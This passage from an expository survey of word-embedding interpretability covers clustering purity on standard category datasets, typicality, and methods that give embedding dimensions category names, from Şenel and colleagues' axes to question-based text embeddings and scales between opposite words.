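In all three versions, the first coordinate separates the animals from the vehicles perfectly. The clusters change because k-means gives more weight to directions in which the words are spread widely. So whitening can lower an embedding's purity without destroying an axis.

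Clustering can still help someone build axes. The boundary between two k-means clusters is always flat and perpendicular to the line joining their centres, so if two categories form clean clusters, the direction from one centre to the other is an axis that separates them. But someone has to compute that axis, because the clustering score doesn't show that any existing dimension points that way.

### The standard datasets and the 2014 comparison

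Studies repeatedly use the same four collections of words, two of them in more than one version. The last column of the table gives the estimated purity of random clusters to the nearest 0.05, assuming that all clusters and categories are the same size.

| Dataset | Words | Categories | Purity by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almuhareb and Poesio (AP) | 402 nouns | 21 | 0.15 |
| BLESS | 200 nouns, half of them animate | 17 | 0.20 |
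| Battig, small version | 83 nouns | 10 | 0.30 |
| Battig, large version | 5,231 words | 56 | 0.05 |
| ESSLLI 2008, nouns | 44 nouns | 6 | 0.35 |
| ESSLLI 2008, verbs | 45 verbs | 9 | 0.35 |

Both versions of Battig come from category lists that the psychologists Battig and Montague published in 1969, and a score "on Battig" can refer to either version. For example, *Embedding Compression with Isotropic Iterative Quantization* (2020) uses the large version, while *Don't count, predict!* (Baroni, Dinu and Kruszewski, 2014) uses the small one. Descriptions of ESSLLI also vary. *Unsupervised Post-processing of Word Vectors via Conceptor Negation* (2018) lists 44 concepts in 9 categories, while *Don't count, predict!* lists 6 categories.

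Baroni and colleagues wanted to know whether vectors trained to predict words, as in word2vec, were better than the older vectors made from co-occurrence counts. They built both kinds from the same corpus of 2.8 billion words, with 36 settings for counting and 48 for predicting, and ran 14 tests. For the three categorisation tests, purity in per cent was:

| | AP | ESSLLI nouns | Battig, small |
|---|---|---|---|
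| Counting, best setting for each test | 66 | 84 | 98 |
| Predicting, best setting for each test | 75 | 86 | 99 |
| Counting, worst setting | 24 | 43 | 38 |
| Predicting, worst setting | 65 | 82 | 88 |
| Best earlier system | 79 | 91 | 96 |

Baroni and colleagues called the result across all 14 tests a resounding victory for prediction. The categorisation results support this less firmly. With the best settings, the two methods differ by only about one noun on ESSLLI and Battig, where a noun is worth 2.3 and 1.2 points respectively. On AP the gap is 9 points, or about 36 nouns. When each method had to use a single setting for all 14 tests, prediction still led on AP, 71 to 64, but counting led on ESSLLI, 84 to 77. Prediction's advantage is clearest in the worst settings, because a poor choice lowered the counting vectors' scores far more. Specialised systems with hand-made rules or syntactic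 analysis had already scored higher than both methods on AP and ESSLLI.

The corpus can matter more than the method. *From communities to interpretable network and word embedding* tested five methods on BLESS. The best purity was 0.83 with vectors from the British National Corpus, but 0.41 with vectors from a smaller American corpus. The weakest method got 0.23 on the smaller corpus, barely above chance.

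Researchers also have no agreed clustering method, as the survey *Evaluating Word Embedding Models* (2019) points out. *Embedding Compression with Isotropic Iterative Quantization* runs two methods and keeps the higher purity score for each embedding, which raises its scores slightly compared with work that runs only one.

### Language models and human categories

A language model has a static embedding at its input, which also covers word fragments, and a contextual embedding in each layer. In *From Tokens to Thoughts* (2025), Shani, Soffer and colleagues clustered the vectors of more than 40 language models, along with those of word2vec and GloVe. They took their human categories from psychology experiments of the 1970s, with 1,049 items in 34 categories. They could not include closed models such as GPT-5, whose internal vectors are not public.

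All the models agreed with the human categories better than chance. AMI was typically about 0.55 in each model's best layer. BERT-large, a small model from 2018, reached 0.60 and matched or beat models a hundred times its size. Shani and colleagues report that word2vec and GloVe come close to the best layers of much newer models. This is more impressive because choosing the best layer after seeing the scores favours language models, while a static embedding has only one set of vectors.

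The scores for the models' static vectors are harder to trust. The main text gives an average AMI of about 0.45, but the appendix table has no value above 0.29. The table also contains negative values for normalised mutual information, a related measure that cannot be negative.

Language models do much better when they get a description instead of a bare word. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, gave Llama 3 70B a definition of each object and took the vector from which the model would predict the object's name. They then assigned each object to the category with the nearest centre, which was correct for 90.6% of objects, compared with 77.9% for fastText. These percentages can't be compared with purity scores, because this method uses the human categories to compute the centres, whereas k-means finds the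 groups without them.

### Are typical members closer to the centre?

People find a robin a more typical bird than a penguin. If an embedding organised categories the same way, typical members would lie closest to the centre of their category. Purity cannot test this, because it counts the robin and the penguin equally when both are clustered with the birds.

Shani and colleagues compared similarity in the embedding with human typicality ratings and found mostly weak correlations. These are the rank correlations for the static vectors of four models, on the three experiments that supplied the ratings:

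| | Rosch 1973 | Rosch 1975 | McCloskey and Glucksberg 1978 |
|---|---|---|---|
| word2vec | 0.44 | 0.35 | 0.44 |
| GloVe | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.35 |
| BERT-large | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.25 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.16 |

The BERT-large layer with the best clusters did worse than the static vectors, with correlations of −0.12, 0.15 and 0.03. A layer can therefore produce good clusters without ordering the words well within them.

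However, it is unclear what these correlations measure. The method section describes the similarity between each item and the name of its category, such as *robin* and *bird*, but the captions of the results tables describe the similarity between each item and the centre of its cluster. These two similarities can differ a lot, because the word *bird* has uses that the names of particular species don't share.

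Li, Teng and colleagues (2026), in *Representational alignment yields generalizable safety in language models*, measured distance to a centre for actions in ten moral categories, such as harm and fairness. They averaged the vectors of the most typical actions in each category and checked whether other actions lay closer to this average when people found them more typical. In 23 language models, the correlation in the best layer averaged 0.37 and never exceeded 0.55. Ordering actions by distance therefore partly matches people's ordering, but not nearly well enough to replace human ratings.

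One reason may be that a centre is too simple a description of a category. Sasano and Korhonen (2020) used the positions of a class's vectors to predict which words belong to it, and found that a model based only on the centre did not perform well enough. A category can be long in one direction and narrow in another, so two words at the same distance from the centre need not be equally good members. The size of the category may matter too. In *How Humans and LLMs Organize Conceptual Knowledge* (2025), which covers 187 Italian categories, language models were worse at identifying the more typical of two members in categories for which people had named many members.

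### Words that cluster for other reasons

Two words can name the same kind of thing, like *dog* and *cat*, or belong to the same scene, like *dog* and *leash*, which occur near many of the same words, such as *walk* and *park*. *Disentangling Similarity and Relatedness in Topic Models* (2026) calls these relations taxonomic similarity and thematic relatedness, and notes that some widely used word-similarity tests mix them. An embedding that groups *leash* with words for dogs loses points on a dataset sorted by kind, but would gain points on one like SEMCAT, whose categories include themes such as cooking.

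Grindrod and Grindrod (2025), in *Word Meanings in Transformer Language Models*, divided the static vectors of the language model RoBERTa into 200 clusters. One cluster contains words for the same kind of thing, body parts. Another contains *medication*, *pharmaceutical*, *chemicals* and *bacteria*, which share only a theme.

A more direct test is to check whether a word is closer to another word in its category or to one that shares only its theme. *Prosodic Structure as a Critical Component in Phonemic Language Modelling* (2026) compares each word with a same-category word, a thematically related word and an unrelated word, and counts how often the same-category word is the most similar. This detects thematic grouping that purity would miss if the dataset contained no thematically related words from different categories.

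People do not always judge words of the same kind to be closer than words linked by theme, though. *Cat, Rat, Meow* (Linhardt, Neuhäuser and colleagues, 2025) compared language models with people who were asked which of two words was closer in meaning to a third. For *cat*, most people chose *meow* over *rat*, but all 17 models without instruction training chose *rat*. A model that groups words strictly by kind can therefore match a dataset without matching the judgements of the people it is supposed to represent.

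Words with several senses cause a different problem. K-means puts each static vector in exactly one cluster, so *bat* cannot be with both the animals and the sports equipment. Shani and colleagues counted dictionary senses for their words and concluded that ambiguity could not explain their results. But at least half of the words they counted had more than one sense (the median was two), and *running* had 52. Xu and colleagues categorized 85.1% of objects correctly using vectors with one entry per sense, 7 points more than with fastText, which suggests that separating senses helps. The definitions they gave to Llama also avoid the ambiguity, which may account for part of its higher score.

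Some clusters have little to do with meaning. In RoBERTa, Grindrod and Grindrod found clusters of words ending in *-ing* or *-ed*, and others with only capitalised words. The names *John*, *Michael* and *Robert* appear in two different clusters, depending on whether a space comes before the name. Grindrod and Grindrod set aside 74 of the 200 clusters, mostly because these contained symbols, word fragments or variants of a single word, and listed 67 as clear examples of grouping by meaning.

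Word frequency could have a similar effect. GloVe vectors partly encode how common a word is, so a rare animal name may lie closer to a rare tool name than to *dog*. A simple check is to compare the average frequency of the words in each cluster. Words missing from the embedding also need care. *Embedding Compression with Isotropic Iterative Quantization* gives them all the average vector, which puts them in the same cluster whatever they mean.

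### Choosing the number of clusters

In the standard test, the dataset provides the number of clusters. This makes the task easier than exploring a new vocabulary, where the number is unknown. Şenel and colleagues warn that embeddings can miss groups that people expect and form others that they don't, so some clusters will have no interpretation.

The silhouette score is a common way to choose the number of clusters, *k*, without human categories. It is high when words are much closer to their own cluster than to the next nearest one, and it is often highest for a few broad groups. Iyer, Koyejo and Shani (2026), in *Compression of Emotion in Language Model Representations*, clustered seven language models' vectors for 36,308 Reddit comments, which people had labelled with 27 emotions or as neutral. In every model the silhouette score was highest for two clusters, which roughly separated positive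 from negative emotions. Agreement with the 28 labels kept rising well beyond two clusters and came within 5% of its maximum at 13 to 17.

Using more clusters gives finer but less stable groups. *Clozing the Gap* (2026) ran k-means five times on GPT-2's static vectors for each of several values of *k*. The resulting clusters matched less closely across runs as *k* grew, but always far better than chance. A cluster that appears in only one run is weak evidence of a concept.

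Even at the best number of clusters, agreement with the 28 emotion labels was low, with an AMI of about 0.2. Iyer and colleagues recovered the labels much better with a linear classifier, which learns a direction for each label. It scored 0.36 to 0.40 on unseen comments, where 1 is perfect and random guessing would score below 0.04. A category can therefore have a usable direction even if its members don't form a cluster. Iyer and colleagues did not test whether such directions can separate close neighbours such as fear and nervousness, which often fell into the same cluster.

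## Giving each dimension the name of a category

If someone finds a direction for every category on a list, a word's scores on these directions form a new vector in which each number is labeled with a category. The new vector for *frog* might begin with its scores for *animals*, *art* and *cooking*. Researchers have computed such vectors from embeddings that were already trained, and have also changed the training so that each dimension has a category from the start. Since 2024, others have applied the idea to whole texts, with yes/no questions in place of category names.

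### How much a category stands out on one dimension

In 2017 Şenel and colleagues mapped GloVe vectors onto the 110 categories of SEMCAT, which required measuring how strongly each of GloVe's 300 dimensions relates to each category. A category's average value on a dimension is a poor measure of this, because the whole vocabulary may have a similar average. Words for jobs average about 0.38 on dimension 221 and 0.44 on dimension 57, but they stand out only on dimension 57. The whole vocabulary averages 0.37 on dimension 221 and −0.05 on dimension 57.

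They also wanted to take account of spread, because a category whose words all have nearly the same value may be special even if that value is average. They chose the Bhattacharyya distance, which measures how little two distributions overlap:

$$D = \frac14 \ln\!\left(\frac14\left(\frac{\sigma_p^2}{\sigma_q^2}+\frac{\sigma_q^2}{\sigma_p^2}+2\right)\right)+\frac14\cdot\frac{(\mu_p-\mu_q)^2}{\sigma_p^2+\sigma_q^2}$$

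Here μₚ and σₚ are the average and standard deviation of the category's words on one dimension, and μ_q and σ_q are those of all other words. The first term grows as the two standard deviations become more different, and the second grows as the averages move apart. The distance is 0 if the averages and standard deviations are equal, and has no upper limit. In GloVe the largest value was 0.63. The formula is for values that follow a bell curve, which was a good approximation for all 300 dimensions.

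The earlier example of the car words, which lie close together near the centre of dimension 133, shows how the formula works. With averages of −0.08 for the car words and −0.04 for the vocabulary, and standard deviations of 0.15 and 0.35, the two parts are

$$\tfrac14\ln\!\left(\tfrac14(0.184+5.444+2)\right)=0.161 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \tfrac14\cdot\frac{0.0016}{0.145}=0.003$$

so the distance is 0.164, and 98% of it comes from the difference in spread. For job words on dimension 57, the difference in averages is much larger, at 0.49. If both groups had a standard deviation of 0.35 there, the distance would be 0.245, all of it from the averages. The two distances are of similar size, but the next step can make good use of only one of them.

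### From distances to named scores

Şenel and colleagues first rescale every GloVe dimension to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Then they divide each category's 300 distances by their sum, so that each category's weights add up to 1. Without this division, compact categories would have larger weights than loose ones. For example, the words for metals lie close together, so their category has large distances on most dimensions, while the words in the *pirate* category are scattered, so its distances are small.

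A distance is never negative, so each weight also needs a sign. Şenel and colleagues make it negative if the category's words have a lower average than the other words. Job words on dimension 57 keep a positive weight because 0.44 is higher than −0.05. A word's score for category *j* is then

$$\text{score}_j=\sum_{i=1}^{300} s_{ij}\,\frac{D_{ij}}{\sum_m D_{mj}}\,z_i$$

where *zᵢ* is the word's rescaled value on dimension *i* and *sᵢⱼ* is the sign, 1 or −1. Suppose there were only two dimensions, and animals had a distance of 0.3 with a positive sign on the first and 0.1 with a negative sign on the second. The weights would be 0.75 and −0.25. A word with the values 2 and −1 would score 0.75×2 + 0.25×1 = 1.75 for *animals*.

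This formula can't represent a category that lies in the middle of a dimension. The car words on dimension 133 are on average only 0.11 standard deviations below the vocabulary's average, so a typical car word gains 0.11 times the weight. A word two standard deviations below average gains 2 times the weight, about 18 times as much, although hardly any car words lie that far down. The dimension therefore raises the *car* scores of the wrong words. A formula that scored closeness to −0.08 could represent this, but it would no longer be linear. Dropping the first part of the distance when computing the weights would be a simpler remedy.

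The weights also depend on the arbitrary choice of coordinates. Suppose a category's words average 2 units above the others on one dimension and 1 unit above on another, and all spreads are equal. The distances depend on the squares of these differences, so the weights are in the ratio 4 to 1. The resulting axis is 14 degrees from the first dimension, but the category's average is 27 degrees from that dimension. If the embedding is first rotated so that the average lies on the first dimension, the axis and the average have the same direction. The same words can therefore get different scores after a rotation, even though the rotation doesn't change their similarities.

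Şenel and colleagues retrained GloVe from a different random start and found that each category's total distance, and the number of dimensions on which it stood out, were similar to those in the first run. For example, *math* is concentrated in a few dimensions, while *tools* and *animals* are spread over many. This is reassuring, but it doesn't show that an individual word would get the same scores from both runs.

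An alternative is to use the average vector of a category's words as its axis. A word's score is then its dot product with this average, which stays the same if the whole embedding is rotated. Şenel and colleagues tested this too, and it did worse, perhaps partly because they didn't first subtract the vocabulary's average vector. On dimension 221, where the average across all words is 0.37, most categories probably also average near 0.37. Their axes would then share a large component that doesn't help distinguish the categories.

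### Hidden words and a circular score

To test the axes on words not used to build them, Şenel and colleagues hid 40% of each category's words and computed the weights from the other 60%. For a category with *n* hidden words, they counted how many appeared among the top *n*, 3*n* and 5*n* words of its axis, excluding the words used to build it. They repeated this for ten random splits. They also tried keeping only each category's largest weights and setting the rest to zero. With only the 25 largest, the distance method found more hidden words than the category averages did with any number of weights.

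This is the best evidence that the names fit. The interpretability score of 71.3, against 51.5 for the category averages, is better known but circular, because Şenel and colleagues built the axes from the SEMCAT lists and then scored them on the same lists.

A calculation with random categories gives an idea of how much this matters. Suppose 91 words, the average size of a SEMCAT category, are drawn at random from an idealised vocabulary of 50,000 words with 300 uncorrelated dimensions, and their average vector is used as an axis. Each word makes up 1/91 of that average, which raises its own score on the axis by about √(300/91), or 1.8, standard deviations. With λ = 5, a word counts if it is among the top 455, which requires a score about 2.4 standard deviations above the mean. About 29% of the 91 words reach that score, so the category scores about 29 although its words have nothing in common.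 On a dimension they had not helped to build, they would score about 0.9. A category of 20 random words would score about 80 on an axis built from those same words.

Real GloVe dimensions are partly correlated, which lowers these figures, and the distance weights have a somewhat smaller effect than averages. But the random vectors' score of 5.1 is clearly too low a baseline for axes built from the same category lists used to grade them. A fair baseline would put the same number of words into each category at random, then build the axes from these shuffled lists and grade them on the same lists.

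The published scores contain another sign of circularity. When Şenel and colleagues graded the 110 axes on a random 30 of the 110 categories, the score fell from 71.3 to 38.9, while plain GloVe's fell only from 12.0 to 8.4. With 30 categories, about 27% of the axes can still be matched to the list they were built from. If those axes still average about 71, the others must average about 27. That is well above GloVe's 8.4, so an axis built from one list also picks up words from other lists. But the lists aren't independent, because SEMCAT puts the average word in about one and a half categories.

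High scores outside a word's own categories can also be sensible. *Soldier* scores high for *jobs*, *people*, *pirate* and *weapons*, although SEMCAT doesn't list it under any of them. These scores are reasonable if the name of a dimension means only that the word is related to the category, but they would look like errors to a reader who takes the name to mean membership.

### The same mapping for words in context

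A fixed list of words doesn't work well for contextual embeddings, since *head* can mean a part of the body in one sentence and a person in charge in the next. *Changing the Basis of Contextual Representations with Explicit Semantics* (Ficsor and Berend, 2021) therefore builds its axes from SemCor, a corpus with labels for the sense of each word in its sentence. It uses the 45 broad categories into which WordNet, a dictionary database, sorts word senses, such as *noun.body* and *verb.motion*.

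They also changed the method in two ways. They whitened the vectors, which makes the dimensions uncorrelated as well as equally spread, and they replaced the Bhattacharyya distance with the Hellinger distance. The two are closely related:

$$H=\sqrt{1-e^{-D}}$$

The Hellinger distance lies between 0 and 1. Ficsor and Berend chose it because the Bhattacharyya distance has no upper limit and so overstates the certainty of a dimension when two distributions are far apart. The Hellinger distance also gives weak dimensions more influence. A Bhattacharyya distance of 0.164 is about 16 times as large as one of 0.01, but the corresponding Hellinger distance is only about 4 times as large (0.39 compared with 0.10).

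The change also makes the weights depend less on the coordinates. When the spreads are equal and the averages differ only a little, *D* is proportional to the square of the difference. *H* is then close to √*D*, so it is roughly proportional to the difference itself. In the earlier example, the weights would be in the ratio 2 to 1 instead of 4 to 1, and the axis would point at the category's average however the coordinates were rotated.

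To test the axes, Ficsor and Berend predicted that each word belongs to the category on which it scores highest, after a small adjustment in favour of common categories. They used 6,798 labelled words from four other corpora, so they did not build and grade the axes on the same data. In one version they first rewrote each vector as a combination of a few patterns out of 3,000, which made it sparse (mostly zeros). They compared both versions with logistic regression, a standard linear classifier, on the original vectors. The percentages of correct predictions were:

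| Model | Named axes | Named axes, sparse vectors | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT Base, cased | 65.0 | 69.5 | 74.0 |
| RoBERTa Base | 59.5 | 65.4 | 69.4 |
| XLM-RoBERTa Base | 63.3 | 70.1 | 76.0 |
| SenseBERT Base | 66.1 | 74.6 | 79.5 |

SenseBERT does best partly because its original training included WordNet's categories. Across all the models tested, the sparse version was 2 to 8 points less accurate than logistic regression.

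In the version without sparse vectors, Ficsor and Berend's mapping and logistic regression both start from the same hundreds of unnamed dimensions. Both multiply the vector by one set of weights per category and pick the category with the highest result. Their 45 scores have the same names and are equally easy to read, so the gap of 9 points for BERT Base comes from how the two methods choose the weights. The distances used in the mapping are quick to compute and need no fitting, but they treat each dimension separately, whereas logistic regression adjusts all the weights together to separate the categories. Ficsor and Berend instead attribute the gap to the mapping's interpretability, because logistic regression works on unnamed dimensions.

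Two axes with the same name can also rank words differently. Ficsor and Berend compared their axes with those from an earlier method of Berend's, which assigns the same 45 names but computes the weights from pointwise mutual information. For most models, the average rank correlation between axes of the same name was only about 0.3, although both methods predicted categories reasonably well. For SenseBERT it was between 0.55 and 0.59. As with typicality, an axis can put the right words at the top but order the rest in a way that another method would not reproduce. Someone who used the whole *noun.body* axis to measure how strongly a word relates to the body would get different results from each method.

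Ficsor and Berend also applied axes built from English text to XLM-RoBERTa's vectors for one sentence each in German, Hungarian and Japanese. The expected category was usually among the top three. Three sentences are too few to show that the axes work across languages, and the researchers call for larger tests.

### Training with the names already in place

A mapping adds named scores but leaves the embedding's dimensions unchanged. In 2018, Şenel and colleagues instead used a method they call imparting, which changes GloVe's training so that each of the 300 dimensions would stand for a group of words from Roget's Thesaurus.

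The thesaurus is a tree of increasingly narrow headings. They worked down from the top and stopped at any heading with 452 words or fewer below it. If a heading at the bottom of the tree still had more, they kept its 452 most frequent words. This gave 566 groups. They discarded the 259 smallest and the seven with the rarest words, leaving one group for each dimension.

For each pair of words *i* and *j*, Şenel and colleagues add another term to GloVe's squared error:

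$$k\left(\sum_{l:\,i\in F_l} g(w_{i,l})+\sum_{l:\,j\in F_l} g(c_{j,l})\right)$$

where *F_l* is the group assigned to dimension *l*, *w_{i,l}* is the value of word *i* on that dimension, and *c_{j,l}* is the value of the context vector of word *j*. The constant *k*, which they set to 0.1, controls how strong the addition is. The function *g* falls as its input rises:

$$g(x)=\begin{cases}\tfrac12 e^{-2x} & \text{if } x<0.5\\[2pt] \dfrac{1}{4e\,x} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

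Because training minimises the total, it pushes the values of listed words upwards. The strength of the push is the steepness of *g*, which is 7.4 at a value of −1, 1 at 0, 0.09 at 1 and 0.02 at 2. A listed word with a low value on its dimension therefore moves up quickly. Once the value is high, the push almost disappears, and the word's co-occurrences largely determine its final value.

The groups contain 16,242 different words out of a vocabulary of nearly 300,000, and each word belongs to two groups on average, so the addition directly affects only about 33,000 of the 90 million numbers in the word vectors. The values of unlisted words also change, because words that occur in similar contexts to the listed ones still need similar dot products. On the JUDGMENT dimension, the values of *committee*, *academy* and *article* rose, although the thesaurus group contains none of them. The WARFARE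 dimension has *army*, *soldiers*, *guerrilla* and *mujahideen* near the top, and none of these were in its group either. Such words are better evidence for the name than the listed ones, which the training is designed to put there.

Words with several senses can make a dimension match its name poorly. The top words for TASTE include *polish*, *culture*, *kraków*, *warsaw* and *przeworsk*. *Polish* can mean refinement, which fits the name, but in lower-case text it can also be the nationality. *Przeworsk* is the name of an archaeological culture in what is now Poland. The thesaurus category covers one sense of *polish* and *culture*, but the corpus also contains another. The REDUNDANCY dimension has *drug* and *overdose* near the top, probably because an overdose is a kind of excess. Şenel and colleagues deliberately looked for such failures and say that most dimensions are better.

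Names assigned during training also survive retraining, which labels added afterwards usually don't. The extra term is tied to particular dimensions, so a new training run puts WARFARE in the same position. The evaluation is also less circular than for the 2017 mapping, since the groups come from Roget's Thesaurus and the interpretability score uses SEMCAT. The two sources cover many of the same subjects, though, so a dimension trained on thesaurus words for food is likely to match a SEMCAT list about food. But people in the word intrusion test also correctly identified the intruder much more often with these vectors than with ordinary GloVe.

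### Using both ends of a dimension

Imparting in this form leaves the negative end of each dimension unused. In 2022 Şenel and colleagues introduced BiImp, short for bidirectional imparting, which assigns one group of words to each end, so a 300-dimensional embedding can have 600 names. BiImp also uses word2vec instead of GloVe. Training maximises word2vec's objective, so BiImp subtracts the extra term instead of adding it. That term applies to the positive end, and a matching term for the negative end pushes the words of a second group towards low values.

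The two groups can be opposites, such as *good* and *bad*. Şenel and colleagues also built one dimension from *male* to *female* for experiments on gender bias. But in the main experiments they paired the groups at random. They only made sure that the two groups on a dimension shared no words, since training would push a shared word in both directions along it.

Random pairs use the space efficiently, but they make the numbers harder to read. Suppose a high value on one dimension suggests furniture and a low value suggests disease. A value near zero is ambiguous, because the word may be related to neither or to both, like *hospital bed* if the vocabulary contained it as one entry. The dimension also isn't a scale, because a word can't meaningfully be halfway between furniture and disease.

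Şenel and colleagues tried groups from Roget's Thesaurus and from WordNet. The thesaurus groups gave higher interpretability scores, but the WordNet groups did less damage to the embedding, so they used WordNet for the main comparison. These are the scores at each end, from a formula that counts a theme of five or more words:

| Embedding | Positive end | Negative end |
|---|---|---|
| word2vec | 12.8 | 12.9 |
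| GloVe with imparting at the positive end only | 57.5 | 11.4 |
| BiImp, *k* = 0.1 | 36.2 | 39.1 |
| BiImp, *k* = 0.2 | 42.0 | 46.8 |
| BiImp, *k* = 1 | 52.9 | 57.8 |

BiImp scores far higher than word2vec at both ends. It also scores higher than POLAR, a method based on pairs of opposites, which reached at most 28.6 and 25.9. Şenel and colleagues conclude that BiImp makes the dimensions interpretable without reducing performance on other tasks.

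This conclusion combines results from different settings. The interpretability scores of 52.9 and 57.8 come from the strongest setting, *k* = 1, while the main task results are averages over eight much weaker settings, from 0.025 to 0.2. Average accuracy at the weaker settings was 79.7% on analogies about meaning, against 79.9% for word2vec, and 66.3% on grammatical analogies, against 67.6%. These losses are small, but they were measured on embeddings with lower interpretability scores.

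The same paper shows what happens at the strongest setting, for a hybrid model in which one dimension represents gender and the other 299 represent WordNet groups. Its interpretability scores are close to those of plain BiImp, so it probably gives a good idea of BiImp's losses too:

| | word2vec | Hybrid, *k* = 0.1 | Hybrid, *k* = 0.2 | Hybrid, *k* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability, positive end | 12.8 | 36.9 | 41.2 | 54.3 |
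| Interpretability, negative end | 12.9 | 38.5 | 44.8 | 58.5 |
| Analogies about meaning | 79.9 | 79.1 | 78.1 | 73.3 |
| Grammatical analogies | 67.6 | 66.6 | 65.2 | 45.6 |
| Word similarity | 60.7 | 60.6 | 59.1 | 48.9 |
| Sentiment of film reviews | 80.3 | 80.4 | 79.6 | 79.8 |
| Type of question | 85.8 | 84.6 | 85.0 | 84.2 |

Going from 0.2 to 1 raises interpretability by about 13 points at each end but lowers the score on grammatical analogies by nearly 20 points. One likely reason for the drop is that WordNet lists words in their base form. If a group contains *walk* but not *walked*, the extra term moves *walk* directly and *walked* only indirectly, which disturbs the difference between them. Grammatical analogies depend on such differences being the same for many verbs.

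Results on the two classification tasks hardly change. Both tasks use the average vector of all the words in a text, and a classifier trained on these averages can adapt to the new arrangement. The strongest setting therefore does little harm when someone wants named inputs for a text classifier, but *k* = 0.2 or less is better for comparing individual words.

When a theme must have at least ten words instead of five, the hybrid's interpretability scores at the strongest setting are only 34.1 and 35.4.

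### Dimensions that answer yes/no questions

By 2026, work on named dimensions had largely moved from words to whole texts, and from categories to questions. In a question-based embedding, each dimension is a yes/no question and each value is 1 for yes or 0 for no. A sentence about a study of exercise and health might get 1 for "Is it about health?", 0 for "Is it about politics?" and 1 for "Does it describe research?". A question can be much more specific than a category name, and nobody has to compile a word list for it.

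*Interpretable Text Embeddings Based on Hierarchical Questions* (Oda, Chuang and colleagues, 2026) traces the approach to QA-Emb, a 2024 method in which a language model writes questions for a particular task. A 2025 method, CQG-MBQA, made the questions better at distinguishing texts. It clusters a large collection of texts, then shows a language model a few texts from one cluster and others from different clusters, many from the nearest ones. The model writes ten questions whose answer should be yes for the first cluster's texts and no for the rest.

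Not all of these questions work, so the next step is to test them on a few more texts. The quality of a question is the share of texts from its own cluster that get a yes, minus the share of other texts that do. If four of five texts from the cluster get a yes and one of five others does, the quality is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. When two questions are nearly the same, only the better one stays.

Asking a language model thousands of questions about every new text would be slow, so a small neural network for each question learns to predict the answer from an ordinary text embedding. It trains on a language model's answers for 100 texts. Like the 2017 mapping, this method computes named dimensions from a finished vector with unnamed ones, but it uses example answers instead of SEMCAT's word lists. It can't add information that the ordinary vector lacks, so two texts with the same ordinary vector get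 the same answers to every question.

Oda and colleagues added a hierarchy. They divided 6.8 million texts into 40 clusters, split each cluster into five, and kept splitting until the fourth level had nearly 5,000 clusters. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, wrote the questions for each level. The questions are more specific at lower levels, so a user can choose a level based on how much detail the task needs.

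They tested these embeddings on rating the similarity of sentences, clustering texts by subject, and finding the right document for a query. The scores are averages over several datasets, and higher is better:

| Method | Questions | Similarity | Clustering | Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's embeddings | none | 82.3 | 43.1 | 58.0 |
| AnglE, an ordinary text embedding | none | 85.9 | 42.1 | 56.2 |
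| GloVe | none | 62.7 | 26.4 | 23.7 |
| BM25, a keyword formula | none | not tested | not tested | 43.2 |
| CQG-MBQA, new run | 16,419 | 79.3 | 38.2 | 30.9 |
| Hierarchy, level 4 | 13,914 | 79.3 | 38.0 | 31.6 |
| Hierarchy, level 3 | 3,462 | 78.8 | 36.9 | 27.3 |
| Hierarchy, level 2 | 861 | 74.3 | 32.6 | 16.7 |

Using named dimensions moderately reduces performance on similarity and clustering. The fourth level scores 7 points below AnglE on similarity and 4 points below it on clustering, but far above GloVe on both. Oda and colleagues consider the third level the best compromise, since it has a quarter as many questions as the fourth and scores only about one point lower on these two tasks.

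Performance drops much more on search. Even the fourth level scores little more than half as high as the best ordinary embeddings, and it is behind BM25, which ranks documents by the words they share with the query. BM25 is also easy to interpret, because a user can see which words matched. The question-based embedding beats BM25 on two of the six search datasets but falls far behind on medical and scientific ones. On SciFact, where the task is to find research papers relevant to a scientific claim, it scores 25.4 and BM25 scores 68.7. Finding the right paper often depends on a specific gene or drug, and a fixed list of questions can't cover all of them.

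Even clearly named dimensions take time to read, and a person can't read 13,914 of them. Oda and colleagues measure this effort by the number of questions a person has to read. To explain why two sentences are similar, for example, a person needs the questions whose answer is yes for both. More detailed levels improve the scores but also add shared answers to read. To shorten the list, Oda and colleagues show, in place of each specific question, a matching general one from the level above. Several specific questions often share a general one, so the list shrinks without changing the embedding or its accuracy.

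This shortcut is safe only if a yes to the specific question implies a yes to the general one. Oda and colleagues checked this with a model that judges whether one sentence follows from another. For many pairs of levels, the model judged that the implication held for somewhat more than two thirds of the questions. In one of their examples, the specific question is whether a text relates to health or medical conditions, and the general one is whether it discusses physical or anatomical concepts. A text about the price of health insurance could get a yes to the first, and a reader would then wrongly conclude that it discusses anatomy.

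The answers can also be wrong. In the same example, one text is a seven-word search query about low blood pressure. The network outputs "yes" when the question is whether this "article" is likely to be used in academic settings or coursework, though few people would say that of a search query.

How often this happens depends partly on the threshold, the probability above which the network's answer counts as a yes. Oda and colleagues got the highest accuracy on all three tasks with a threshold of about 30%. At that level, the embedding can record a yes even when the network gives "no" more than twice the probability of "yes". A higher threshold gives fewer yes answers to read and makes them more trustworthy, but it lowers the scores on the tasks. With a threshold of 70% and the same number of questions, general questions tended to do better than specific ones, because most specific questions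 got a no for nearly every text.

The measure of effort counts questions, so it doesn't test whether people understand them or agree with the answers. Oda and colleagues examined only a sample of the questions by hand and say a fuller evaluation with people is still needed.

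## Placing words on scales between opposites

A category axis shows how strongly a word relates to a subject such as animals or warfare. For questions of degree, such as how dangerous an alligator is compared with a dolphin, researchers build axes that run from one word to its opposite.

Psychologists used scales of this kind long before word embeddings existed. Charles Osgood, George Suci and Percy Tannenbaum described the semantic differential in their 1957 book *The Measurement of Meaning*. People rate a word on a series of scales between opposites, such as cold and hot or soft and hard, by marking one of seven spaces. A mark near an end means the word is strongly related to that end, and a mark in the middle means it has no clear relation to either. Studies with hundreds of words and dozens of scales repeatedly found that the scales overlap. For example, people tend to rate soft things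 as kind and strong things as big. Three factors capture much of the variation: Evaluation (good or bad), Potency (strong or weak) and Activity (active or passive).

### Two ways to score a word

The simplest score is a projection. Subtracting the vector of *cold* from that of *hot* gives a direction, and a word's score shows how far its vector extends that way. An, Kwak and Ahn (2018), in *SemAxis*, allow several seed words at each end of the scale:

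$$a=\bar v_{+}-\bar v_{-},\qquad \text{score}(w)=\cos(w,a)$$

Here *v̄₊* and *v̄₋* are the average vectors of the seed words at the two ends.

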